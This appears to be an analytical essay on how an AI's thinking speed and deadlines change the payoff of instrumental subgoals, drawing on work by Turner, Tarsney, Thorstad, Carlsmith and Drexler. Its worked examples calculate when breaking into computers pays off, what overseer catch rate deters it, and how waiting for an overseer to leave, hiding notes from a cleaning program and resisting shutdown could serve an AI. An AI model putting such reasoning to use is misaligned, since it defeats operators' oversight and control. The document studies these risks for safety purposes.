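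Simulation can replace an experiment if the AI already knows enough about what it is simulating. Tom Cunningham, who took part in METR's exercise, suggested that agents could do something similar with people. For every draft report, the agent would give its best guess at what particular colleagues would say about it and what a survey or benchmark would find. He could keep revising and ask for a real review only when it was likely to teach him something new. He would need fewer reviews this way, but he still planned to have a final one. A simulation can also repeat mistakes in the knowledge it is built from, and Amodei argues that some things can't be worked out by logic and need a certain number of real trials.

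An AI can avoid physical delays most thoroughly by choosing work that can be done entirely on a computer. In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed while a friend drops a teacup. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes to that mind (Bostrom says several hours). The mind could order a replacement and read some papers before the cup landed. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might partly cope with such a slow world by being very tiny or virtual. A tiny body has less distance to move, and digital objects can respond in microseconds. This gives an AI with a deadline a reason to prefer writing software or trading online to building a factory. Hanson likewise expects his fast emulated brains to live and work mostly in virtual reality.

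Digital work still involves waiting. Tool calls took more than half of the total time of the developers' agents that Zhu and colleagues timed, although the median request spent only 0.3 seconds on them. A signal takes about 56 milliseconds to go from London to New York and back through optical fibre, even if every computer on the way responds instantly. For an AI running at 100 times human speed, that is 5.6 seconds of subjective time, and at a million times it is nearly 16 hours. An online service may also depend on a person who approves accounts or releases payments during office hours, and making a vaccine or putting up a building involves steps that digital work can't replace.

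## Which instrumental subgoals pay off before a deadline

Suppose an AI has a day to work, and its goal covers only what happens before that deadline. It has no reason to pursue a subgoal that won't help until next week. It may still gain from one that helps within a few hours, and a faster AI can complete more of those. Goals that extend past the deadline raise separate problems.

### The payback test

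Let *r* be the AI's work rate, meaning the useful work it does per hour, and let *T* be the hours left. If the AI simply works, it gets *rT* done. If it first spends *x* hours getting more computers, which raise its rate to *r′*, it gets *r′*(*T* − *x*) done. The detour pays if the second amount is larger, which means

*x* < *T*(1 − *r*/*r′*)

With 24 hours left, a detour that triples an AI's rate of work gets more done by the deadline only if it takes less than 16 hours. The limit is 12 hours if the rate doubles and 2.2 hours if it rises by 10%.

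A higher serial speed-up makes *x* shorter. Suppose getting the computers takes 200 hours of thought at human speed and two hours of waiting for accounts and downloads. At human speed the detour takes 202 hours and fails the test by more than a week. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes four hours and the whole detour takes six. The AI then has 18 hours left at triple its old rate, so it does as much as it would do in 54 hours without the extra computers.

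| Serial speed-up | Length of detour | Hours left afterwards | Work done, in hours at the AI's original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 hours | None | None |
| 10 | 22 hours | 2 | 6 |
| 14.3 | 16 hours | 8 | 24 |
| 50 | 6 hours | 18 | 54 |
| 500 | 2.4 hours | 21.6 | 64.8 |
| No limit | 2 hours | 22 | 66 |

An AI that skips the detour does 24 hours of work at any speed, so the detour starts to help at about 14 times human speed. Above 50 times, the benefit grows slowly because the two hours of waiting don't shrink.

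Because *T* is the time left, the test gets stricter as a run goes on. With nine hours left, a six-hour detour that triples the rate of work only breaks even. An operator watching for resource grabs should therefore expect them early in the run.

With parallel copies, a longer search for more computers can be worthwhile, because a few copies can search while the rest keep working. If one copy in a hundred searches, the longest worthwhile search rises from 16 hours to almost 24 when the extra computers triple the work rate, and from 2.2 hours to 21.8 when they raise it by 10%. However, tripling the output of a hundred copies takes a hundred times as many extra machines as tripling the output of one.

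The detour can also fail. If the AI loses only the six hours when it fails, then at 50 times human speed it gains on average when its chance of success is better than one in six. If the operator responds to failure by stopping the run and discarding the work, the AI needs a chance of at least 44%. An overseer who catches 60% of such attempts would therefore be enough to make the detour a loss on average.

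A successful detour can be worth repeating. If each six-hour round triples the rate again, the AI has time for three rounds and then does 162 hours' worth of work in six hours, at 27 times its original rate. But each round needs three times as many new machines as the last, so a real AI would soon be unable to get enough of them in six hours.

### Tasks that end and tasks that don't

A faster AI also has less need for extra resources. Suppose the task takes a fixed 2,400 hours of human work. The next table compares finishing it unaided with making the same detour first.

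| Serial speed-up | Unaided | With the detour | Under a 24-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 hours | 102 hours | Misses either way |
| 50 | 48 hours | 22 hours | Succeeds only with the detour |
| 100 | 24 hours | 12 hours | Succeeds either way |
| 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 3 hours | Succeeds either way |

The extra computers determine whether the AI meets the deadline only if it runs at between about 45 and 100 times human speed. A slower AI can't get them and still finish in time, and a faster one can finish without them. There is no such range for a task of 240 human hours, because an AI can finish it unaided at 10 times human speed but would need nearly 13 times to get the computers first and still meet the deadline.

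An instruction to finish as soon as possible widens the range of speeds at which the detour to get extra computers helps, but the range still has an upper limit. For the 2,400-hour task, the detour lets the AI finish sooner at any speed below 700 times human speed. Above that, the two hours of waiting add more time than the extra computers save.

An open-ended task has no point at which the AI has done enough. If the instruction is to find as many flaws in a program as possible by the deadline, each extra hour of work can raise the score, so the detour is worthwhile at every speed above 14. The instruction "find ten flaws" would remove the incentive to take the detour once the AI was fast enough to find ten by itself. Drexler's condition that a task must have limited scope, as well as limited time, therefore matters more as AI gets faster.

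Many tasks have a clear end but an uncertain route to it. Suppose a problem takes 2,000 human hours on average, and an AI is equally likely to solve it in any hour of work. At 50 times human speed, the AI has a 45% chance of solving it within a day, or 74% if it takes the detour of acquiring resources first. At 500 times human speed, it has a 99.8% chance without the detour, which would therefore add almost nothing. So resource acquisition becomes possible as AI gets faster, then unnecessary as it gets faster still, unless the operator responds by setting harder problems.

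### The five subgoals within one day

The payback test applies most directly to resources, but it also applies to the rest of Bostrom's five subgoals, because only some versions of each can pay off within a day.

| Subgoal | Can pay off within a day | Stays pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Preventing an early stop | Surviving past the deadline |
| Goal-content integrity | Keeping copies on the original task | Preventing retraining next month |
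| Cognitive enhancement | Reading the manual, writing better notes | Training a large new model |
| Technological perfection | Speeding up a program it will run often | Designing a new chip |
| Resource acquisition | Renting or breaking into computers | Building a data centre |

**Self-preservation** helps an AI meet its goal only while being stopped would lose work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator will stop the run before the AI has delivered anything. Removing that risk is worth up to 5% of the remaining time. If a day remains, that is 1.2 hours, and at 50 times human speed the AI can do 60 hours' worth of human thinking in that time.

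But a faster AI also spends less time exposed to interruption. If the 5% risk is spread evenly over the day, the risk during a 2.4-hour task is 0.5%. Once the AI has delivered its work, this goal gives it no reason to keep running.

**Goal-content integrity** usually concerns retraining, which normally happens between runs. An AI whose goal expires tonight loses nothing if its developer changes the model next month, but it could if the operator changes the instructions at noon, since work on a new task doesn't serve the old one. This isn't a problem for a model that treats following its operator as part of its goal. With many copies, the AI may also need to spend time keeping them on the same task.

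**Cognitive enhancement** can take anywhere from minutes to months. Spending half an hour reading documentation is worthwhile if it makes the AI more than about 2% more productive for the rest of the day. Fine-tuning several models took ten days in Kwa's imagined project, so no gain in ability would make it worthwhile here. An AI might fine-tune one small model in an hour or two if it already had the data and the chips.

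**Technological perfection** follows the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fine-tuning program in RE-Bench more than six times faster. For an AI that would otherwise spend its whole day running that program, this would save up to 20 hours. A faster chip would take months to manufacture, however quickly the AI designed it.

Whether **resource acquisition** pays off before a deadline depends on whether the resource already exists in a usable form. Computers that are already running can be useful within minutes of the AI getting access to them. Money helps if the AI can spend it the same day. A mine, a power station or a seat in parliament can't pay off in a day at any serial speed-up.

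The deadline also makes patience much less valuable. An AI whose goal ends tonight gains nothing by behaving well for months while it waits for weaker oversight or more responsibility. It can still wait until the overseer goes home in the evening. In the example with the six-hour detour, the AI can work normally for up to 15 hours before the detour stops being worthwhile, but each hour of delay reduces the final total by two hours' worth of work.

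Influence over people also often comes too late to help. An AI whose task ends at midnight can benefit from persuading an employee to approve a payment within the hour, but not from winning an official's trust over several weeks or hiding something in the next version of a product.

### Discounting by the step and by the second

Discounting future rewards can also make an agent short-sighted, even without a deadline. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice, an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. The model usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward *n* steps ahead counts for γ^*n* of its full value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) gives a rule of thumb that the agent's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps,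 which is 100 steps here.

That horizon is measured in steps, and discrete-time models don't represent physical time, as *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) points out. At ten seconds per step, 100 steps take nearly 17 minutes, but an agent 50 times faster would finish them in 20 seconds.

Speeding up an agent with a wall-clock deadline gives it more steps in the same amount of real time. In a day, it can take 8,640 steps at ten seconds each, or 432,000 at a fifth of a second each. If an agent instead has a fixed discount per step, speeding it up shortens the stretch of real time that matters to it.

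Designers can make the discount behave more like a clock by fixing a rate per second. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) gives the conversion, where Δ*t* is the length of a step:

ρ = −ln γ / Δ*t*

A discount factor γ of 0.99 per ten-second step discounts future reward by about 0.1% per second. To keep that rate when steps last a fifth of a second, the designer has to raise γ to 0.9998. If γ stays at 0.99, the faster agent discounts future reward more steeply per second.

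The difference changes the payback test. For an agent that discounts at rate ρ and has no deadline, a detour pays if

*x* < ln(*r′*/*r*) / ρ

With γ = 0.99, a detour that triples the rate must take fewer than about 109 steps to be worthwhile. Suppose it takes 50 steps of thinking and a five-minute wait, during which the agent keeps taking steps. If each step lasts ten seconds, the detour takes 80 steps and is worthwhile. After a 50-fold speed-up, the wait alone takes 1,500 steps, so the detour is no longer worthwhile. But if the agent does nothing until the wait is over, and the whole wait counts as one step in the model, the detour takes 51 steps at either speed and is worthwhile. Language-model agents often work this way, getting their next turn only when a tool has finished.

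Discounting also never reduces the weight of the distant future to zero. By the definition of effective horizon in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), 99% of the total weight falls within the first 459 steps when γ = 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so it would outweigh an immediate reward if it were a million times as large. With a finite horizon, rewards after the last step have no weight.

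These formulas describe idealised agents. A developer can't infer how patient a language model is from the discount factor γ used to train it because, as Drexler notes in his report, rewards guide training but aren't necessarily something the trained agent values.

### Turner's theorems and the value of options

The payback test starts from a particular goal, while Alexander Turner and colleagues ask in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) what holds across most goals an agent might have. They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions and counting only future rewards.

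Two of their theorems are central here, as explained in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). The first says that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures available from another, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. The second says that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is at least as likely to be the best action as moving towards the smaller one. "Most" here means that if one swaps the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour the larger set as the smaller one.

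Shutdown usually appears in these models as a state that leads only to itself. It offers a single future, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. The theorems hold for every discount factor below 1, even for very short-sighted agents. But they establish only that at least as many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour entering it, which allows ties, and the tendency can disappear when an agent looks only one step ahead.

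Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room that leads to nine other states, and it can stay in any of the nine. The reward for each state is an independent random number from the same range. An agent that looks one step ahead compares the room's entrance with shutdown, and prefers shutdown half the time. An agent that looks thousands of steps ahead cares almost entirely about the best of the nine states, so it prefers shutdown about one time in ten. Under a fixed deadline, an agent becomes more like the second one as its steps get faster.

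In simulated mazes, an agent's farsightedness changed which positions were valuable. A shortsighted agent (γ = 0.01) had about equal power at every junction, because it could reach several squares immediately from any of them, and it had the least power at dead ends. For a farsighted agent (γ = 0.99), power was concentrated in a few squares near the centre of the maze, from which every other square was fairly close. The same pattern appeared in an irregular maze of 220 squares.

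An AI that can act only a few times before its deadline is like the short-sighted agent, and should care mainly about options within a few steps. One that can act hundreds of thousands of times has reason to seek positions that open up more distant options, such as an administrator's account that controls many machines. Faster thinking gives an AI this reason only if its actions speed up too. An AI that has to wait an hour for the result of each action can act only 24 times a day, however fast it thinks.

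Even in these models, seeking more power isn't always worthwhile. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. A random goal is no more likely to favour the move to the more powerful state. They say that seeking power can be a detour in such cases.

### Tarsney: when more power means more choices

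Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the discounting and the repeated rewards. He models an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events, with an outcome at the end of each branch. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from there. Under the simplest of his four definitions, one position gives more power than another if its set contains every lottery in the other's set and at least one more.

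He then considers an agent that maximises expected value and has random goals, with no outcome favoured in advance. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose greater power in this sense. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Survival fits the definition because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually match by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. Tarsney is more cautious about money and computing power, because the claim that they help with every goal relies on a lot of idealisation.

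Under a deadline, each of these things uses up time, so an hour of reading takes an hour from the run. The payback test shows when a detour is still worthwhile. An AI that can do 54 hours' worth of work after its detour can do nearly everything it could have done in 24 hours without it. The exceptions are jobs that need an early start. For example, a plan that includes 20 hours of waiting no longer fits once the AI has spent six hours getting computers. In that case, neither the set of options with the detour nor the set without it contains the other, so this definition doesn't rank them.

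Tarsney proves that this gap can't be closed in general, because no complete ranking of positions by power predicts the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. His proof uses two kinds of agent, and a choice between two options with four possible outcomes illustrates them. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to a half and gives the other three a sixth each.

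- An agent that is easy to please, and dislikes only one of the four outcomes, picks the first option. It is then certain to be satisfied, compared with a 5/6 chance under the second.
- An agent that is hard to please, and likes only one outcome, picks the second. Its chance of success is 1/2, compared with 1/3 under the first.

The wording of a task can likewise affect which subgoals are tempting and how tempting they are. An AI with plenty of time for a fixed task is easy to satisfy, because it will succeed in nearly every scenario. It gains most from protection against the few exceptions, such as being stopped early. An AI trying to get the highest possible score by midnight is harder to satisfy and gains more from extra computers.

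Tarsney expects the general argument to be most predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. He expects it to be much less predictive in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An AI with one day to act among today's slow institutions is in the second situation, so the time and risk of each step matter more than the general argument.

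### Thorstad: what the theorems leave out

Passing the payback test shows only that a step would help. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI risk often treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents reach a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

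His own example is that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. An AI could pass up six hours of break-ins for similar reasons. The payback test measures how tempting a subgoal is, but we need other evidence to tell whether a given model would act on it. Passing the test also doesn't make a subgoal catastrophic, since renting a few servers can pass.

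Thorstad makes three objections to the use of Turner's theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk:

- The theorems support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown. That an AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity is a different claim, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense.
- Developers might easily remove the tendency. They could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. By the theorem's own reasoning, most agents would then go to Dreamland.
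- Swapping rewards between states says little about a real agent. Most ways of swapping a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out decent.

The Dreamland objection implies that either developers can lure most AIs into a harmless trap, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are worth about the same to it. The second is more plausible, but if it is right, counting an agent's options doesn't predict its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown is much weaker too.

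This objection is weaker against the payback test, which doesn't average over random goals. An AI that has to find as many flaws as possible by midnight will find more with three times the computers, whether or not extra computers would serve most other goals. The objection about competing values still applies in full.

Thorstad discusses a case in which haste is part of the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours so that it can test many treatments at once, which is the quickest way to find a cure. Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, which refused, saying it would cause needless harm. He takes this as a sign that models that understand human instructions are less likely to pursue one goal at any cost. A single chat reply is weak evidence about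 how an agent with tools and a deadline would act, but it is some evidence against the assumption that an AI would take the instruction literally and ignore everything else.

### The case for short-horizon AI

If short deadlines remove most long-term scheming, developers might try to build only AI with short-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that such systems would provide most of the benefits of AI. Their examples of short-term goals include winning a game of chess, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification, where people can judge each result on its own. Long-term goals, such as making a company as valuable as possible over a decade, need strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until the outcome is known.

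Their main claim is that better thinking helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. The world is chaotic, so beyond some horizon the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Detailed weather models beat simple ones for the next few days but not for a date next year. An AI would therefore have a smaller advantage over a human as a chief executive than as an engineer. To take control, a long-term AI would have to beat people who have short-term AI to help them.

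As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. This suggests that firms don't choose their leaders mainly for the ability these tests measure. The scores are weak evidence about AI, because none of these men could think 50 times faster than the others or work as a thousand copies.

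For an AI with a wall-clock deadline, the argument about chaos makes decade-long schemes look unpromising, but a one-day plan lies within the range where forecasts are good and better thinking helps. A copy at 50 times human speed can put 1,200 hours of thought into predicting a single day. Taking over the world would require more than a one-day plan. Barak and Edelman mention setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret, all of which take far longer than a day. Breaking into a poorly protected computer network may take a day or less.

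Barak and Edelman also argue that training for short-term results won't produce long-term goals unless the two are linked. Their example is an AI programmer that earns a reward for each task when its code passes the tests. Suppose that, once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, lose the reward for that task and collect easy rewards afterwards. They don't expect it to do this, because training rewarded each task separately and never taught it to maximise the total.

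That reasoning supports the view that a deadline can separate one run from the next, but the deadline gives no protection within a run. The same programmer could cheat on the tests for its current task, because the reward arrives before the deadline. The essay also acknowledges in a footnote that training in short episodes might accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals, but suggests this would be easier to avoid than aligning an AI that is meant to have them.

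One of the two readers who raised objections in comments on the essay wrote that an AI needs to find only one clever strategy that works, so the essay has to show that no such strategy exists. This is a fair objection to the essay's title, but less so to its text, which presents the claims as likely rather than proven. The objection is stronger for a fast AI with many copies, which can examine thousands of strategies in a day and needs only one that passes the payback test.

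The other reader questioned the division of jobs. Scientists may work on a programme for decades before it succeeds, as when Grigori Perelman completed Richard Hamilton's approach to the Poincaré conjecture, while many companies plan only for the next quarter. If good engineering and science need long-term planning, an AI that is useful for them will have to learn it. A developer could still give such an AI a short-term goal, but could no longer rely on the AI being unable to plan long-term as a safeguard.

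Competition could also undermine a policy of building only short-horizon AI. Even if AI trained for long-term results were only slightly better, say by as much as 50% more computing power would achieve, almost everyone might choose it. The length of task that counts as short could also keep growing if companies always build for the longest tasks they can currently manage. The policy would then allow day-long tasks this year and month-long tasks a few years later.

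An AI whose goal ends with its current run can also be dangerous. Suppose training leaves it wanting only to lower a number on its computer that once recorded its errors, and to do so before the run is over. It has no reason to gather power for a later run, but it would gain by taking control of the machine and changing the number directly if it found a way to do so during the run. A slow AI would have to come across that opportunity by chance, whereas a fast one may have time to create it.

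### Can training remove the temptation?

Drexler would reply that training for efficiency can remove a system's capacity for off-task planning, if the training penalises computation heavily enough. He compares such a system to a race car, which can't carry a load of passengers because its designers optimised it for something else. The penalty needn't match the market price of computing, so a developer can set it as high as necessary.

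Efficiency training works well against subgoals that don't pay off before the deadline. An AI that spends part of a one-day run planning for next year gets less done, so ordinary training for results already discourages such planning. Drexler states the method's limit when he writes that a system's unknown activities "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". Getting extra computers is costly, but it is relevant to an open-ended task. If the training environment allows an AI to get them and the score measures only results, efficiency training will strengthen the habit of doing so.

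The remedy has to be his other condition, a penalty for using resources and causing side effects, and the penalty has to grow with the AI's speed. Suppose the AI in the flaw-finding task finds one flaw per human hour of work, with plenty left to find. At 50 times human speed, the six-hour detour raises its total from 1,200 flaws to 2,700, so a penalty worth 2,000 flaws would make the detour unattractive. At 500 times human speed, the detour raises the total from 12,000 to 32,400, and the same penalty would be far too small to deter it.

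Capping the number of flaws that count would be simpler. If the score stopped rising at 1,000 flaws, both AIs could reach that cap unaided, so neither would gain anything from the detour, even without a penalty.

A penalty for planning has a similar problem if it is based on time. An AI running at 50 times human speed does an hour of human planning in 72 seconds, so a per-second penalty for the same planning shrinks as the AI gets faster. A per-token penalty avoids this, but neither kind covers computers that the training process can't monitor. If an agent plans on a stolen machine, the operator isn't billed for the computation, and the penalty applies only if someone detects the theft.

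The race-car comparison also suits a specialised system better than a general one. Developers of a translation system can leave out the ability to plan a break-in because translation doesn't need it. A language model used as a programmer, researcher and security tester needs much of that ability for its ordinary work. Drexler says it is an open question how many tasks could be handled by systems as specialised as those for translation.

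His report also describes a case that a deadline would do little to prevent. He imagines giving a system trained by reinforcement learning full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. If the system is fast enough to prepare the attack overnight, the bet can pay off before the market closes the next day.

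## Goals and effects that continue after the deadline

A publisher gives an AI until 5 p.m. to plan the marketing of a book that comes out next spring. If the AI's goal is high sales, its goal horizon is next year, although its cut-off is this afternoon. It won't be running in April to answer a bookshop's email, but by 5 p.m. it can schedule a year of advertisements and write a plan for the staff to follow. It could also leave a program on the company's server that keeps posting a fake review every week, even though the publisher stopped the run on time.

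An AI whose goal ends with the run has less to gain from a detour as the deadline approaches, because the detour has to help within the hours that remain. If its goal extends into next year, ten minutes spent on the review program at 4:45 can help for months. At 50 times human speed, the last fifteen minutes also give one copy twelve and a half hours of thinking. The operator therefore has to watch the end of the run as closely as the beginning.

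### Two meanings of "episode"

Whether a model has such a goal depends partly on its training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AIs will perform well in training in order to gain power later. He calls such models schemers and estimates a chance of about 25% that one plausible kind of training would produce a schemer. A schemer usually needs a goal that extends beyond the training episode, and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode".

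The intuitive episode is any natural-seeming unit of activity that developers reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the results of its actions. Suppose a model acts at noon, and at 12:10 the developer adjusts it based on how many gold coins it has collected. Coins that arrive at 1:00 can't affect that adjustment, so the incentivized episode lasts ten minutes. If training takes six months in total, no incentivized episode can be longer than six months.

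Developers may assume that the two coincide when they don't. Carlsmith illustrates this with a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Each agent gets 10 points if they all give, and only 1 if they all take. But on any given day, taking earns the agent 1 point more than giving. If training optimizes each day's points separately, it should teach the agent to take.

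Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which a basic training method did teach agents to take. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes taught them to give, although it was supposed to ignore rewards on later days. In one set of results, three agents learned to take and two ended up giving almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith tentatively attributes this to Q-learning tracking the average reward for each action. An agent that usually gives will mostly do so on days when it has also received 10 points, which makes giving look profitable.

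Selection between models can have a similar effect. If a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, this selection favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to win the last one.

For an AI with a deadline, the next run could correspond to the next day's agent. Calling each run an episode doesn't make a model indifferent to later runs. Shortening the time limit doesn't either, because the operator sets the limit after training has shaped the model's goals.

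### How a goal comes to outlast the episode

Training can give a model a goal that extends beyond the period whose results training rewards (the "incentivized episode"), because different goals can earn the same reward. "Get gold coins in the next ten minutes" and "get gold coins over all time" may lead to the same behaviour for ten minutes. Carlsmith suggests that goals don't come with time limits by default, so limiting a model's goal to the episode takes extra work. A model given five minutes for a maths problem may still have the goal of getting it solved after the time is up.

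Training discourages a long-term goal when pursuing it lowers the model's reward. For example, a model with five minutes to solve a problem might spend them writing to ask the world to solve it within the next century, because it thinks the problem is more likely to be solved that way. It would score badly, and training would make it less likely to do this again. Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering a model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and then train it to refuse. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might refuse the offer so that its developers don't change its goal.

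Developers may also want a model to care about the distant future. They can't wait a year to reward each attempt at raising a company's annual profit, but a supervisor can immediately reward actions that seem likely to raise it. If this works, the model learns to pursue next year's profit. Safety training has long-term aims too, because an AI that cared only about what happens before its deadline would have no objection of its own to causing harm afterward. A model should refuse to help build a bomb, for example, even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

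Models might also develop long-term goals in two more speculative ways. A model with a jumble of short-term impulses might reflect on them and conclude that its real goals are long-term. Training might also lengthen a model's goal because schemers score well. Carlsmith is unsure about this second route because training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step would have to improve its score. For example, making a model's curiosity last slightly longer might not lead to any scheming, and so might not improve its score.

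A model could learn to measure time in clicks or tokens instead of hours, so that it expects to have, say, 100 clicks to finish a task. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because the episode is a span of calendar time and the model's units may not match it. A limit of 100 clicks might last ten minutes at one speed, 12 seconds at 50 times that speed, or several days if the model has to wait for a user's replies.

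Putting a deadline in the goal itself can give an AI much less reason to seize power. Carlsmith compares maximising the number of paperclips across all time and space with making "between three and five paperclips before 5 pm EST today". An AI can achieve more than 99% of the second goal by ordinary means, so seizing power would add little. But if a model's goal is a score in a database that nobody ever changes, it has a reason to keep control of the database indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore advises caution about training methods that edit earlier rewards.

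### A month-long episode

Carlsmith also considers a model whose incentivized episode lasts a calendar month. If the model cares only about reward within the episode, it has a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process, as long as this would increase its reward before the month ends. It still has no reason to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years, and training punishes it for giving up reward within the month for their sake.

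He thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets more practice at predicting and weighing distant results, which would be useful to a schemer. He also has a vaguer intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model used to caring about a month will more easily come to care about the indefinite future.

His month is calendar time, and his example doesn't include the model's thinking speed. The table is therefore an inference from his example, using the measures of speed and waiting from earlier sections. It shows how much thinking one copy can do in a 30-day month, and how long it would take to carry out a plan that needs 10,000 hours of thinking and 20 days of waiting.

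| Serial speed-up | Thinking in 30 days | Time to finish the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 hours | 437 days |
| 10 | 3.6 work-years | 62 days |
| 50 | 18 work-years | 28 days |
| 100 | 36 work-years | 24 days |
| 1,000 | 360 work-years | 20.4 days |

At human speed the plan takes more than a year, so a model whose goals cover only the current month gains nothing by starting it. Above about 42 times human speed, the plan fits into the month. The goal horizon is 30 days in every row, but a faster model can complete larger plans within that time.

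Carlsmith points out that if any takeover is at least six months away, a model with a shorter episode has no incentive to attempt or support one. This reassurance holds if the six months would mostly be spent waiting for factories, approvals or other physical and human processes. It is weaker if the estimate assumes months of planning at human speed, because a fast AI could need much less time. Carlsmith also notes that rapid AI progress could give schemers a chance to escape sooner.

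### How effects outlast a run

An AI's work can have effects long after the run ends, whether or not the AI cares about them. The three cases in the table differ in how much they depend on the AI's goal.

| What lasts | Does speed help? | Do copies help? | Must the AI's goal outlast the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that others act on later | Yes, until people can't check them all | Yes, with the same limit | Only if it plans the later effects for their own sake |
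| Notes or work for later runs | Yes, if later runs can use it | Yes: one surviving note may be enough | No, if the task rewards a good handover |
| A project made of short tasks | Yes, except for waiting | Yes, where tasks are independent | No: whoever starts the runs can have the long-term goal |

The first case includes most useful work. An engineer may use an AI's bridge design for years, and a bug in code it wrote can cause damage long after the AI has stopped. Carlsmith distinguishes between work that an AI optimises to impress its supervisor, like software that looks good to a manager who can't program, and work that it optimises to help a later takeover, like software that embezzles money. A careless supervisor might accept either, but an AI whose only goal is a high score today has no reason to make the software embezzle.

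Fast copies can produce far more work than people can check. If a thousand copies each write one report an hour and one reviewer needs an hour to read each report, 999 reports go unread every hour. People may then use the work without checking it, or leave most of it unused.

An AI model could have effects after its deadline by influencing the goals of later models. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model can't escape from its developer, but a model two generations later will be able to. The first model can use that opportunity only if it influences the goals of its successor, and the successor does the same to the third model. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, the chance that both work is 4%. The first model might not need to do this if similar training gives all three models similar goals anyway.

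Notes are a more direct link between runs. A coding agent that has to stop at 5 p.m. can record what it has tried so that the next day's agent doesn't repeat it. It doesn't need a goal that extends past the deadline to do this if its instructions ask for notes and its score depends on them. But an agent that has such a goal could use the same notes to pass on a stolen password or a plan.

Running many copies makes such messages harder to remove. Suppose a thousand copies each hide a note, and a cleaning program has an independent 99% chance of finding each one. On average, about ten notes will survive, and the chance that none survive is less than 1 in 20,000. This estimate is too pessimistic if all the copies choose the same hiding place, since finding one note would then lead the operator to the rest.

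Long projects can also consist entirely of short tasks. A 10,000-hour project might contain 1,250 tasks of eight hours each. At 50 times human speed, each task takes 9.6 minutes, so copies running one after another could finish them in a little over eight days. A ten-minute limit on each run would hardly slow the project down. If the tasks were independent, a hundred copies working in parallel could finish them in about two hours.

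Carlsmith thinks this arrangement could be useful for AI safety. He expects that AIs with short-term goals could do much of the research needed to keep more powerful systems under control, such as running short experiments, finding bugs and testing security. People could judge each result soon after receiving it and consider the long-term side effects themselves.

Some writers, including Yudkowsky, doubt that this is enough. They argue that making AI safe may require a large, long-term project that people can't carry out themselves, so it may require a superhuman AI with a long-term goal. Carlsmith answers with an example in which someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only about the reward for that suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI's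 best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. Carlsmith says such an AI may be better understood as a series of separate agents, each with a very short horizon.

The example depends on the person being able to judge the steps. Li and colleagues measured a verification gap, which shows that choosing the right answer can be hard even when one is available. Carlsmith acknowledges that some safety tasks may be too hard to check, though he expects this to usually result in plans that look good and fail, rather than plans designed for takeover. He also accepts that developers may be unable to build AIs with only short-term goals, that somebody could easily turn such an AI into a long-term agent, and that AIs trained directly for long-term goals may work better.

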